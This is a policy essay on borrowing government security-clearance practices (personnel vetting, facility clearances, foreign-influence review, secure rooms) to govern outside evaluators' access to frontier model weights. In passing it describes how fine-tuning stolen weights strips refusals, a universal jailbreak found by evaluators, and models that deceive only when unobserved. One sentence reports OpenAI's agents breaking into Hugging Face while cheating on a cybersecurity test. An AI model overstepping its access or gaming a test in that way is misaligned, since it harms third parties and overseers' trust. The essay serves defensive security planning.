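# National security clearance regimes as a model for access to frontier model weights

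## Why outside access to model weights raises a security question

A security clearance is a government's formal finding that it can trust a person with classified information up to a stated level. Governments built clearance systems because secret information is useful only if people work with it, and anyone who works with it can leak it. Developers of the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, now face a similar problem. They have promised to let outsiders test those models for dangerous abilities and faulty safeguards, and some of the most informative tests bring testers close to the model's weights, the file a thief would most want to steal.

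Outside evaluators test a model without working for its developer. They include nonprofit research groups, companies, academics and government institutes. Whether they should need something like a clearance to access the weights depends first on what a stolen copy is worth.

### What a thief gets

A language model is a very large arithmetic procedure. It takes in text as numbers and combines them with stored numbers, called weights, to predict the next piece of text. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them repeatedly to improve the predictions. The finished weights are the product of the developer's spending on data, computing and research. In its study of how to protect weights, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

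Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from them anyway. These are 2024 figures for older models, but running a model costs so much less than training one that the exact values hardly matter.

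A developer can change a leaked password or close the account of a customer who abuses a hosted model, but it cannot get back a copied weights file. The copy runs without any connection to the developer, and anyone who has it can copy it again. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

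Someone who steals the weights can also remove the safeguards. Some safeguards are filters on the developer's servers that read requests and answers and block the bad ones, and a stolen copy runs without them. Others come from training, in which the developer pairs dangerous requests with refusals and the weights shift until a refusal becomes the likely output. But whoever holds the weights can continue training them. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a small set of examples, can pair the same requests with helpful answers and shift the weights back. This takes little computation compared with the original training, because the knowledge is already in the model and only the refusals have to be removed.

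The size of model weights does favour the defender. Frontier models reach terabytes, as RAND notes, which makes copying easier to monitor or prevent. An engineer might memorise a model's architecture, but nobody can memorise its weights. Many state secrets fit on a sheet of paper, so any rules borrowed from clearance regimes have to allow for this difference.

### How deep a test has to go

Evaluators do much of their work without access to the weights. With black-box access, they can send inputs to a model and read its outputs but cannot see its internals. This is enough to test whether a product's safeguards hold. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed six hours of expert effort to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the safeguards, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI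 said that it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly run the tests that would have confirmed the fix, so even black-box evaluation depends on the developer's cooperation.

A refusal also hides what a model can do. If a model declines to write attack code, the evaluator doesn't learn whether it could have written the code. Developers therefore sometimes provide black-box access with the safeguards off or reduced, so that evaluators can test raw capability. Anthropic and OpenAI did a mild version of this in 2025, when they tested each other's public models and relaxed some of the safeguards external to the model, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* describes.

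An evaluator with fine-tuning access supplies training examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on them using its own machines, and the evaluator tests the result. This lets the evaluator find out what someone who stole the weights could turn the model into and how much retraining that would take, which the evaluator could not learn from prompting alone.

Access can go deeper still, to the activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes between input and output. An evaluator who can record them can test whether they differ between an obvious safety test and an apparently real task, even where the model's answers look the same. This matters because an honest model and one that deceives only when nobody is checking may produce identical text when tested. *Diagnosing AI*, published by Scale, a company that sells evaluations, says that deception is hard to rule out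 from outward behaviour alone. It also says that researchers have traced exactly how a model reaches an answer in very few cases, so access to activations provides evidence about deception but not yet a reliable way to detect it.

Finally, an evaluator may have the weights themselves. The evaluator can then, for example, compare two checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at different points in training) number by number to see which parts of the model a round of safety training changed.

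Weight-level access lets an evaluator read, run code on or alter a model's weights or activations. Fine-tuning through a developer's interface is a borderline case, since the evaluator changes the weights without seeing them. An evaluator with weight-level access doesn't need a copy of the weights and can work at the developer's terminal while the file stays where it is. This is safer, but code that can read the weights to study them can also send them elsewhere unless something stops it. For systems that must withstand insiders, RAND recommends that people reach the weights only through narrow software interfaces, and that any code touching the weights use as little external code as possible, all of it well established. A researcher's home-made tool for probing activations is nearly the opposite of what RAND recommends.

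### Five levels of protection

How much this matters depends on who is trying to steal the model. RAND grades the security of a system by the attacker that it could probably defeat:

- SL1 stops amateurs, including experienced hackers who attack at random.
- SL2 stops most professionals who act opportunistically, with moderate effort or no particular target.
- SL3 stops cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
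- SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, among them intelligence agencies that can run more than a hundred such operations a year.
- SL5 would plausibly stop the operations to which the most capable of those institutions give top priority.

RAND's security levels account for insiders only from SL3 upward. RAND excludes them from the threat model for SL2, but warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. An evaluator who is given a workspace and a login to do research is an insider for these purposes, regardless of employer. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and planted job candidates as well as software attacks.

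### Clearance in outline

Governments combine vetting with other protections for classified information. The American system has five parts, which are designed to work together. The government investigates a person's background before granting a clearance. A company or university that handles classified work needs a facility clearance, which requires a similar review of its ownership, managers and safeguards. The most sensitive intelligence stays in an accredited room, known as a sensitive compartmented information facility or SCIF. Even there, cleared people see only the information their assigned task requires, a rule called need-to-know. Finally, the law punishes unauthorised disclosure. Vetting sometimes passes the wrong person, but need-to-know limits how much that person can disclose. The room keeps documents in, but people can remember what they read, so the threat of prosecution has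 to deter them from disclosing it after they leave. Applying only one part to AI evaluators would leave out the other four that it was designed to work with.

### What outside evaluators have now

The US government already tests unreleased models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* says these gave it access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* calls the company's agreement voluntary. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers. The government's announcement, reposted in OrangeSlices' *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI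 National Security Testing*, says the parties had renegotiated the earlier partnerships.

Press accounts differ slightly on the new terms. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the testing will take place in classified environments. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* states only that the agreements support such testing, which is the safer reading. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, CAISI had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers also supply versions with reduced safeguards.

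That establishes one depth, black-box access with safeguards reduced. The public descriptions contain nothing about fine-tuning, activations or weights. Testing in a classified environment might mean that a developer installs the model on isolated government machines, in which case the weights would be there too. It might equally mean a secure line to the developer's own servers. (Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, has since set a classified threshold for models with strong cyber capabilities.)

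AI companies have promised private evaluators more access than they have given them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. In September Anthropic pledged to admit "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that their access would be comparable to an employee's, allowing them to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same month. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that by the end of September six companies had also signed a voluntary White House document pledging to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

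OpenAI published its first terms on 16 November, for four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a passage offering them some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including model checkpoints and source code. A checkpoint is a set of weights, but "access" to one could mean only the ability to send it prompts. The terms for each assessor are more informative. The blogger thezvi reproduces OpenAI's version of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and two of the assessors published their own versions in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

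| Assessor | Access in the published terms | Depth that this establishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Sampling checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), with records of the model's behaviour and of monitoring | Black-box, on unreleased checkpoints |
| Apollo Research | Six staff for four months, with selected models and checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | At least black-box; anything deeper is unspecified |
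| Transluce | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal, plus raw chains of thought and selected internal evaluations | Black-box, plus text that ordinary users do not see |
| Goodfire | Analysis of model internals, to monitor and debug training runs | Activations, by implication |

A chain of thought is the working text that a model writes before its answer. Reading it raw is a privilege for an evaluator, but it is still output and doesn't show the model's activations. Only Goodfire's task clearly requires weight-level access, and its terms are the vaguest of the four. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that nobody has defined the "deep access" Goodfire will have.

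These terms do not provide for an evaluator to take away a copy of the weights, and some details suggest that this would not be allowed. The protocol in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a secure on-site environment. Transluce's staff will use OpenAI-provided devices. OpenAI must approve each staff member beforehand and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

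Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, was blunter, complaining in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Von Arx has the stronger argument about what Altman promised, but an evaluator could read every internal message without getting any closer to the model weights.

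Anthropic's arrangements are less clear. It named Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that the details of access were still under negotiation. In the same month Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. It is unclear from this description whether the six can reach the weights. A developer that follows RAND's advice for SL3 keeps the number of people with authorised access to the weights small, so most of its employees have none. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that six people cannot audit a frontier lab, and wanted the number to grow as the models become more capable. He is probably right, but adding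 researchers would also increase the number of insiders.

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that developers fear embedded staff could carry proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Together with OpenAI's approval of individual staff and its on-site environment, these measures begin to resemble a private clearance system, run by companies that cannot search government files on the people they let in.

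## How people are vetted

People cannot apply for a US security clearance on their own. RAND explains that an applicant must need classified information for official duties, and a US government agency must sponsor the application. An engineer at a defence contractor meets both conditions through the contract. An outside evaluator who wants to study a company's model usually meets neither, because the weights belong to a private company and the government has not classified them, however dangerous they may be.

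Evaluators who also work for the government may be able to get a security clearance. Those who help CAISI with any classified testing, or work with the classified threshold in Executive Order 14409, may need access to classified information, and an agency may be willing to sponsor them. The clearance would exist to protect the government's information, but it could also reassure a developer.

### From questionnaire to investigation

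Once an agency sponsors an evaluator, she first fills out Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a long questionnaire about where she has lived, studied and worked, her relatives and their citizenship, her foreign contacts and travel, and any debts, drug use or arrests. She also signs releases that let investigators collect records about her. Much of the form's value comes from the fact that a knowingly false answer is a federal crime, so an applicant who hides a foreign contact risks prosecution if an investigator finds it.

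Agencies grade each position by how much damage the person in it could do, and the grade sets the tier, which determines how deep the investigation goes. Secret clearances fall in the moderate-risk tier, where investigators mostly check records. For Top Secret, in the high-risk tier, they also interview the applicant and people who know her. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most of these investigations and charges the sponsoring agency for each. In recent years, a Top Secret case has cost several thousand dollars and a Secret case several hundred. The Defense Department pays for investigations of contractors' employees. These sums are trivial next to the cost of training a frontier model, and the wait for a clearance is a bigger obstacle.

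### The decision

An adjudicator, who has usually never met the applicant, then compares the file with the thirteen guidelines of *SEAD 4* (2017), a directive from the Director of National Intelligence. The guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology.

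Each guideline lists conditions that raise a concern and conditions that can lessen it. Under the financial guideline, the concerns include unfiled tax returns, concealed gambling losses and "unexplained affluence", meaning a lifestyle or money transfers that a person's known income cannot explain. Debt gives someone a reason to accept a bribe, and sudden wealth may mean they have already taken one. A concern can lessen if the behaviour happened long ago.

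The adjudicator weighs the thirteen results together under a "whole-person" test, without a formula. The test considers how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, whether they have changed and whether somebody could use it to put pressure on them. Federal rules in the eCFR describe this as examining "a sufficient period of a person's life" to reach an affirmative finding of eligibility. The government must be satisfied that the applicant is reliable, so it can refuse clearance without proving disloyalty, and under *SEAD 4* any remaining doubt counts against the applicant.

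AI evaluators might have more trouble than most applicants with two guidelines. A researcher with co-authors in several countries has a lot to explain under the guideline on foreign influence. And people who are good at breaking into computer systems sometimes learned by doing it without permission, which is a concern under the guideline on information technology. An adjudicator can excuse both, but only after reviewing them, which takes time.

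### Starting early and staying cleared

The government often lets people begin work before it has finished checking them. The Code of Federal Regulations allows temporary eligibility even at the Top Secret level. According to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting reform, about 80% of workers undergoing vetting start before the final decision. They do so based on partial evidence, such as a clean form, fingerprints and the record checks that most often reveal problems. The percentage is based on incomplete agency reporting and includes many jobs that need no clearance.

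Letting new employees start work before their vetting is complete makes sense where their access grows slowly, but much less sense for roles with access to model weights, because a thief needs only one opportunity.

Clearance used to last until the next periodic reinvestigation, which for many people came every five years. In the early 2020s the government replaced most of these reinvestigations with continuous vetting, which the staff manual of the IRS, the US tax agency, describes as seven automated record checks running in real time. Security officers can now learn of an arrest soon after it happens. Cleared people must also report some things themselves, including foreign travel, close foreign contacts and serious money trouble. These reports complement the record checks, which may reveal a bankruptcy but not a new friendship with an intelligence officer.

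Continuous vetting produces many alerts that staff have to resolve. The Performance Accountability Council reports that DCSA's backlog of alerts needing investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. ClearanceJobs, a careers site for cleared workers, reports that contractors told DCSA an open alert can stop a cleared employee from moving to a new contract or programme, with no reliable date for an answer. Evaluators who move between developers every few months would face this delay more often than an engineer who spends a decade on one aircraft.

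### Months against weeks

ClearanceJobs also published the averages that DCSA gave an industry advisory committee in 2026 for contractors' first clearances:

| Phase | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Adjudication | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

For an evaluator waiting to start, the totals in the table matter most, and they are in line with findings from GAO, Congress's auditor. A GAO director testified that a Top Secret clearance takes over 200 days, 80% longer than the government's goal, according to the Subcommittee on Government Operations' *Hearing Wrap Up*. GAO itself found that average Top Secret times lengthened from 2022 to 2025. The government's Performance Accountability Council reports shorter times, 60 days for high-risk investigations and 40 for moderate-risk ones,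 but it counts only the fastest 90% of cases and leaves out adjudication, which is now the longest phase.

DCSA hopes that AI will speed up vetting. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quotes an official who wants AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then pass the result to a human. It may, but the 2026 averages don't yet show an improvement, and faster record checks would do little to shorten the four months that a file spends in adjudication.

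A pre-release evaluation is much shorter than the clearance process. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes the framework that followed Executive Order 14409, under which developers give the government access to a model for up to thirty days before release. An average Top Secret case takes eight times as long. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI would be over before the investigation was half done, and Apollo's four months would end while the case was still in adjudication. Even a preliminary decision might take most of the thirty days. *DCSA Processing Times*, a post on a recruitment site, gives an average of 23 days for preliminary decisions in high-risk cases in early 2026, though it also reports that GAO found most of the official timing statistics it sampled to be inaccurate.

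A clearance requirement could work only with evaluators who are already cleared. They can move between employers quickly. Within the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, accepting vetting done elsewhere takes up to two days. A standing pool of cleared evaluators could be ready whenever a developer finishes a model, but it would leave out specialists whom nobody thought to clear, such as a virologist whose knowledge becomes relevant only when a model does unexpectedly well on a virology test.

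### The British version

The United Kingdom has similar levels of vetting. The lowest is the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which checks identity, work history and criminal convictions. ADS (2025), the trade body for British aerospace and defence companies, points out that this is pre-employment screening and not a formal clearance. The higher levels, in ascending order, are a counter-terrorist check, Security Check and Developed Vetting.

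Security Check is the usual requirement for regular access to SECRET material. Officials examine the applicant's questionnaire, criminal and credit records, and anything MI5 holds on them. Developed Vetting is for people with frequent, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET material. It adds a review of the applicant's finances, a long and personal interview, and conversations with people who know them. The American system divides its levels in roughly the same way, with records checks for the lower level and interviews added for the higher one.

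Sponsorship in the UK works much as it does in the United States. According to *Clearance and classification*, a page on the UK government's website, suppliers handling higher-classification information need a government sponsor, usually through a contract, and their staff need an acceptable "nationality profile". A British academic who wanted to study a company's model could not obtain Developed Vetting on her own initiative, just as an American academic could not obtain a US clearance that way.

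### A private imitation

Evaluators and most AI company staff cannot get clearances for working with weights, so some security specialists have designed a substitute. The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit that works with security staff from the frontier developers on defences against the most capable states. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), proposes that a developer give every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights, and review the levels each year.

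People at all five levels complete a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government form but checked only against sources that a private company may lawfully use. The levels differ mainly in the interviews and in what each person agrees to:

| Level | Vetting | Obligations added |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Private SF-86 | Non-disclosure agreement; acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Private SF-86 | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
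| SenL-4 | The same, plus verified interviews with the person and with references | Acceptance of two-person approval for critical operations; notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4 | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

The developer repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. This is far more frequent than the government's old five-year cycle, but a private company cannot enroll its staff in the government's automated checks, so it has to rescreen them instead. Monitoring at work also increases with the level. At the lowest level, the developer periodically checks criminal records and audits accounts, and on the most restricted systems it closely monitors what custodians do.

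An outside evaluator would not fit easily into these levels. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the secure areas unescorted, and only in pairs. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and vendors, needs a SenL-5 escort at all times. Making an evaluator a SenL-5 custodian of the weights for a six-week project would be odd, so a developer following the draft would probably give evaluators a lower level and an escort. Much of the protection would then come from the escort, regardless of the evaluator's answers on the form.

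Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance. They warn that it may not be enough against the attackers they have in mind, who could spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation, and they justify two-person approval partly by the weakness of private vetting. Their caution seems right, since an intelligence service with that much money can give a recruit a clean financial record and sincere references. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) makes the broader point that foreign agents are difficult to catch even with world-class personnel security.

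### What a private employer lacks

A commercial screening firm can search court records and credit files, and check with former employers and universities. Government investigators can also search criminal and immigration databases closed to most employers, and check whether a name appears in intelligence reports. Those reports, which no employer can buy access to, are probably the most useful of these sources for guarding against foreign intelligence services.

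*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 experts from industry, government and research. It lists vetting adapted to sensitive AI work among the measures on which companies and government need to cooperate, but the experts did not include it in their ten most important priorities.

Someone who lies on a private questionnaire may lose a job, but does not face the federal criminal penalty for lying on the government's SF-86. Employers who copy the government's questions can also be sued. ClearanceJobs warned contractors that using the SF-86 to screen job applicants is a "huge mistake". The form covers subjects such as mental health and birthplace, and anti-discrimination law limits how employers may use such answers in hiring.

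California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, has an Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) that applies when an employer hires an outside firm to investigate someone for employment purposes. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written authorisation and give the person the right to request a copy of the report. These protections are sensible for ordinary jobs but awkward for counterintelligence, because a real agent could learn what the investigators had found and what they had missed. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can stop companies from carrying out foreign-influence checks at all.

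It is less clear whether ICRAA covers outside evaluators. The law clearly applies when a Californian research group commissions a report on its own employee, but a developer that investigates another organization's employee before granting them access is not clearly doing so for employment purposes. Thiergart and colleagues list ICRAA among their open questions, along with how to screen people who are not US citizens.

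The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 also bars most private employers from using lie detectors on job applicants. Government agencies may use them, and the *Trusted Workforce Policy Index* lists a separate directive, SEAD 2, on when. This is probably the least important difference between government and private vetting. Citing the Director of National Intelligence, Brickfield writes in a law journal article that few intelligence positions require a polygraph or a psychological examination.

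### An offer of federal help

The government could fill some of these gaps without granting anyone a clearance. In section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the president told the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency to form partnerships with companies to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include", among other help, "assisting with personnel vetting". Companies need not take part, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

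President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, so its 120-day deadline fell on 3 October 2026. The deadline applies to the partnerships, not to any particular form of help, so the agencies could have met it by sharing threat intelligence without vetting anyone. Section 4(c) does not require them to publish what they agree. A partnership that did include vetting might help vet only a company's own staff, because the memorandum does not mention outside evaluators in this context.

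Just Security suggests that the government could help by doing the checks, keeping anything sensitive and sending the developer only a recommendation on access. This would avoid much of the ICRAA problem, because the developer would have no counterintelligence report to hand over. Congress could also exempt a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs from the state's procedural rules. But a recommendation without reasons would be hard to challenge. The developer could not tell whether a refusal was based on evidence that the evaluator was a recruited agent or only on a relative in a country of concern, and the evaluator could not correct mistakes in the evidence because she would not see it.

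### Who decides

People who are denied a government security clearance have little recourse in the courts. The Navy denied one to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, over past convictions and a drinking problem, and he lost his job. He appealed to the board that reviews federal dismissals. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board could not examine whether the denial was right, because predicting who will keep secrets is a judgment for the executive branch. Lower courts have since applied the same reasoning to their own reviews. They may check whether an agency followed its procedures, and they sometimes hear constitutional claims, but they do not review the merits of a denial.

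Applicants have some recourse inside the executive branch. Under a Department of Defense directive, contractors' employees can contest a denial before an administrative judge, who decides whether a clearance would be "clearly consistent with the national interest". The directive does not cover sensitive compartmented information or special access programmes, the categories with the tightest controls. An essay in Open Casebook concludes that the process gives little weight to the individual's interest and the ability to appeal is fairly limited.

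For most clearances this is harsh on individuals but tolerable for the public, since a contractor can usually find another engineer. Evaluators are different because their job is to report bad news. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearance held by Chris Krebs, the former head of the government's cybersecurity agency, who had defended the integrity of the 2020 election. He also ordered them to suspend clearances at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. A government with a stake in one developer's success, or hostile to another, could use the same power against an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

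Private vetting has a more immediate conflict of interest, because the developer would be choosing its own examiners. OpenAI already approves each member of its assessors' staff. A developer has good reasons to want this power, since it bears the loss if the weights leak, knows its own systems and can decide in days. But it also has a reason to reject the evaluator most likely to embarrass it, and outsiders can't check whether a rejection on security grounds is justified. Even an honest developer might prefer people it already knows.

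British ministers see highly classified papers without being vetted. The Institute for Government explains that elected politicians are exempt by long-standing principle. Whatever its origin, the exemption keeps officials from choosing who oversees them. Evaluators are not elected, so exempting them would be hard to defend. But the same concern is a reason not to let the organisation under examination decide whether its evaluators are cleared.

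The government could run the checks, and an independent panel could make a single decision on each person that applies to all developers. The panel would have to work from published criteria, meet a deadline and give at least a summary of its reasons. A developer could object to a particular person but would have to persuade the panel. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a related proposal to use independent assessment and published criteria in choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to models under Executive Order 14409.

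A less ambitious version would leave the decision with the developer but have an inspector review how it decides. *Industry Personnel Security Assurance* (Industry Security Assurance Centre, 2021), a British government framework, is a precedent. It sets standards for how companies screen, monitor and investigate their own workers. Under a similar framework for AI developers, an inspector could compare every refusal with the people the developer had let in. That would not reinstate a rejected evaluator in time for a thirty-day test, so the research group would also need the right to send a substitute at once. If the developer rejected the substitutes too, the inspector could investigate the pattern.

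## How organisations are cleared and rooms accredited

Most evaluators work for an organisation that pays them, keeps their notes and decides who else sees the results. If a foreign government has influence over that organisation, vetting its researchers individually will not reveal that influence. The US government therefore vets the organisation as well, and it separately approves the rooms where people handle its most sensitive information.

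### Clearing an organisation

The rules for contractors are in part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Their official term for a facility clearance is "entity eligibility determination", which is more accurate because the clearance applies to the organisation, not its building. Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, an organisation, like a person, cannot apply for its own clearance. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it for work that requires classified information. Sponsorship can start at the bidding stage, so a research group that hopes to do classified testing for CAISI wouldn't have to win the contract first.

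The organisation must exist under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of lawful dealings. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official who runs its insider threat programme must all hold clearances. The last two must be employees and US citizens. The agency can also ask for other managers to get clearances, or let the organisation formally exclude them from classified information.

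A facility clearance lets an organisation's staff see classified material, but they may not store it in their own office until the agency has approved the safeguards there. A small evaluator could therefore get a clearance without building secure storage and do the classified work on somebody else's premises. This arrangement would suit model weights, since a developer wants to know who owns or controls an evaluator but does not want to send the weights to the evaluator's office.

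The agency can end a clearance once the organisation no longer needs it, so a group that works from one short contract to the next might have to start the process again each time. An organisation can also get a limited clearance for a single, narrowly defined contract, but the sponsoring agency must explain why the need is compelling and formally accept the risk. A developer could use the same approach for a single evaluation, and it would be clear afterwards who had approved the evaluator's access.

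Individuals can sometimes avoid this process. For security purposes, the same rules in the eCFR treat a consultant as an employee of the contractor that hires her. She may see classified information only on that contractor's premises or on authorised visits. An academic could work for a developer on similar terms without anyone having to vet her university, but she would answer to the security office of the company she was examining.

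### Foreign money and foreign directors

For many evaluators, the hardest part of the review would be foreign ownership, control or influence. An organisation counts as being under it if a foreign interest has the power, even if unused, to direct its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or damage classified work.

The review starts with the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025), or SF-328. The form has nine questions about owners, directors, contracts, grants, debts and income, and each "yes" answer requires supporting documents.

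Suppose an American non-profit evaluates AI models on a budget of $4 million a year. A British foundation gives it $500,000 and a Swiss donor gives it $150,000. One of its seven directors is a Canadian citizen who teaches at a university in Toronto. The non-profit would have to answer yes to the questions about foreign directors and foreign grants. It would also have to declare the director's university job, because the form covers any position a manager holds with a foreign body, and board members count as managers.

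The form also asks whether any foreign source provides 5% or more of income or gifts, and the British grant is 12.5%. It then asks whether foreign sources together provide 15% or more, and here they provide just over 16%. The second threshold used to be 30%, according to *Are We All Clear?* (2025) by the law firm Holland & Knight, so the non-profit could have answered no on the older form. A newer version came out in February 2026, but it keeps both thresholds, according to Jones's *FOCI and the SF-328*, a post on a job site for cleared workers.

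Non-profits must also break down any foreign membership by country and give details of any foreigner with special rights in the organisation. Universities must count the foreign graduate students and staff in the school or programme that would do the work. At a March 2026 meeting on industrial security, one speaker urged DCSA not to force universities into a copy of the process for companies (Information Security Oversight Office, 2026). Her request was reasonable, since a university department has no single manager who controls what its professors do, and it may have students from thirty countries.

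An organisation that answers "yes" on the form can still be cleared. Officials consider its answers together with the foreign country's record of espionage against the United States, any security agreements with that country and the sensitivity of the information. Presumably a grant from a British foundation would worry them less than one of the same size from a Chinese state fund. But if they find that a new applicant is under foreign influence, it cannot have access until it has put a remedy in place.

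Many of the standard remedies deal with foreign shareholders. If a shareholder has too few votes to elect a director, a board resolution that excludes the shareholder from classified matters may be enough. If the shareholder is entitled to a board seat but doesn't control the company, the company may need a security control agreement and at least one outside director who is a cleared American. An owner who controls the company can keep minority representation on the board under a special security agreement, or hand the voting rights to cleared Americans under a proxy agreement or voting trust. According to DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, managers who need clearances under a proxy agreement or voting trust must be US citizens living in the United States.

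None of this helps a non-profit without shareholders, which would have to use the remedies for other kinds of influence. It could change the terms of the grants, pass a board resolution and exclude the Canadian director from anything classified. It could also raise more from American donors. About $330,000 would bring the foreign share of its income down to 15%, but the British grant would stay above 5% unless the budget grew past $10 million. A group that refuses money from AI developers to protect its independence may struggle to find those donors. The non-profit could also separate the people doing the classified work from the rest of the organisation. In a group of fifteen, that could mean putting three researchers in another room, where they cannot discuss their findings with the colleagues best able to check them.

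A developer could ask these questions without the government's help. The Department of Defense estimates that the form takes an average of 100 minutes to complete, although our non-profit would need longer to collect its documents. The developer couldn't compare the answers with intelligence reports, but it would at least learn who funds the evaluator. A form for model weights should also ask about domestic funders, because developers worry about leaks to rivals and the SF-328 covers only foreign ties. A non-profit that took half its money from a rival American developer could answer no to all nine of its questions.

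### How long it takes, and how well it works

DCSA aims to finish vetting an organisation, including its foreign ties, within 14 days of receiving the paperwork in 90% of cases and within 30 days in the rest. If the organisation needs a remedy, DCSA allows another 45 days on average. These targets can hardly include the personal clearances of the three officials, which take more than six months on average, according to ClearanceJobs. The agency can grant an interim clearance but doesn't have to.

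Applicants also lose time on the paperwork. Jones says in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, another post on the same job site, that DCSA receives 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete. Most research groups would be first-time applicants with no security staff, so they are probably more likely than defence contractors to have a package returned.

Clearing an organisation doesn't guarantee that it will stay secure, which is a good reason to keep inspecting it. In the 2025 fiscal year, DCSA carried out more than 4,600 security reviews and documented over 800 security violations and more than 1,000 open vulnerabilities at cleared contractors' sites, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). These figures don't show how serious the problems were.

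### What makes a room secure

Before anyone may use a SCIF, an accrediting official has to approve it under Intelligence Community Directive 705, or ICD 705.

Thiergart and colleagues summarise the construction rules in their draft SL5 standard. The walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, with no gaps where ducts and cables pass through. They also block enough sound to prevent eavesdropping. Alarms cover every entrance, and motion sensors cover the space inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if people leave material out in the room, or within 15 minutes if they lock it in approved containers.

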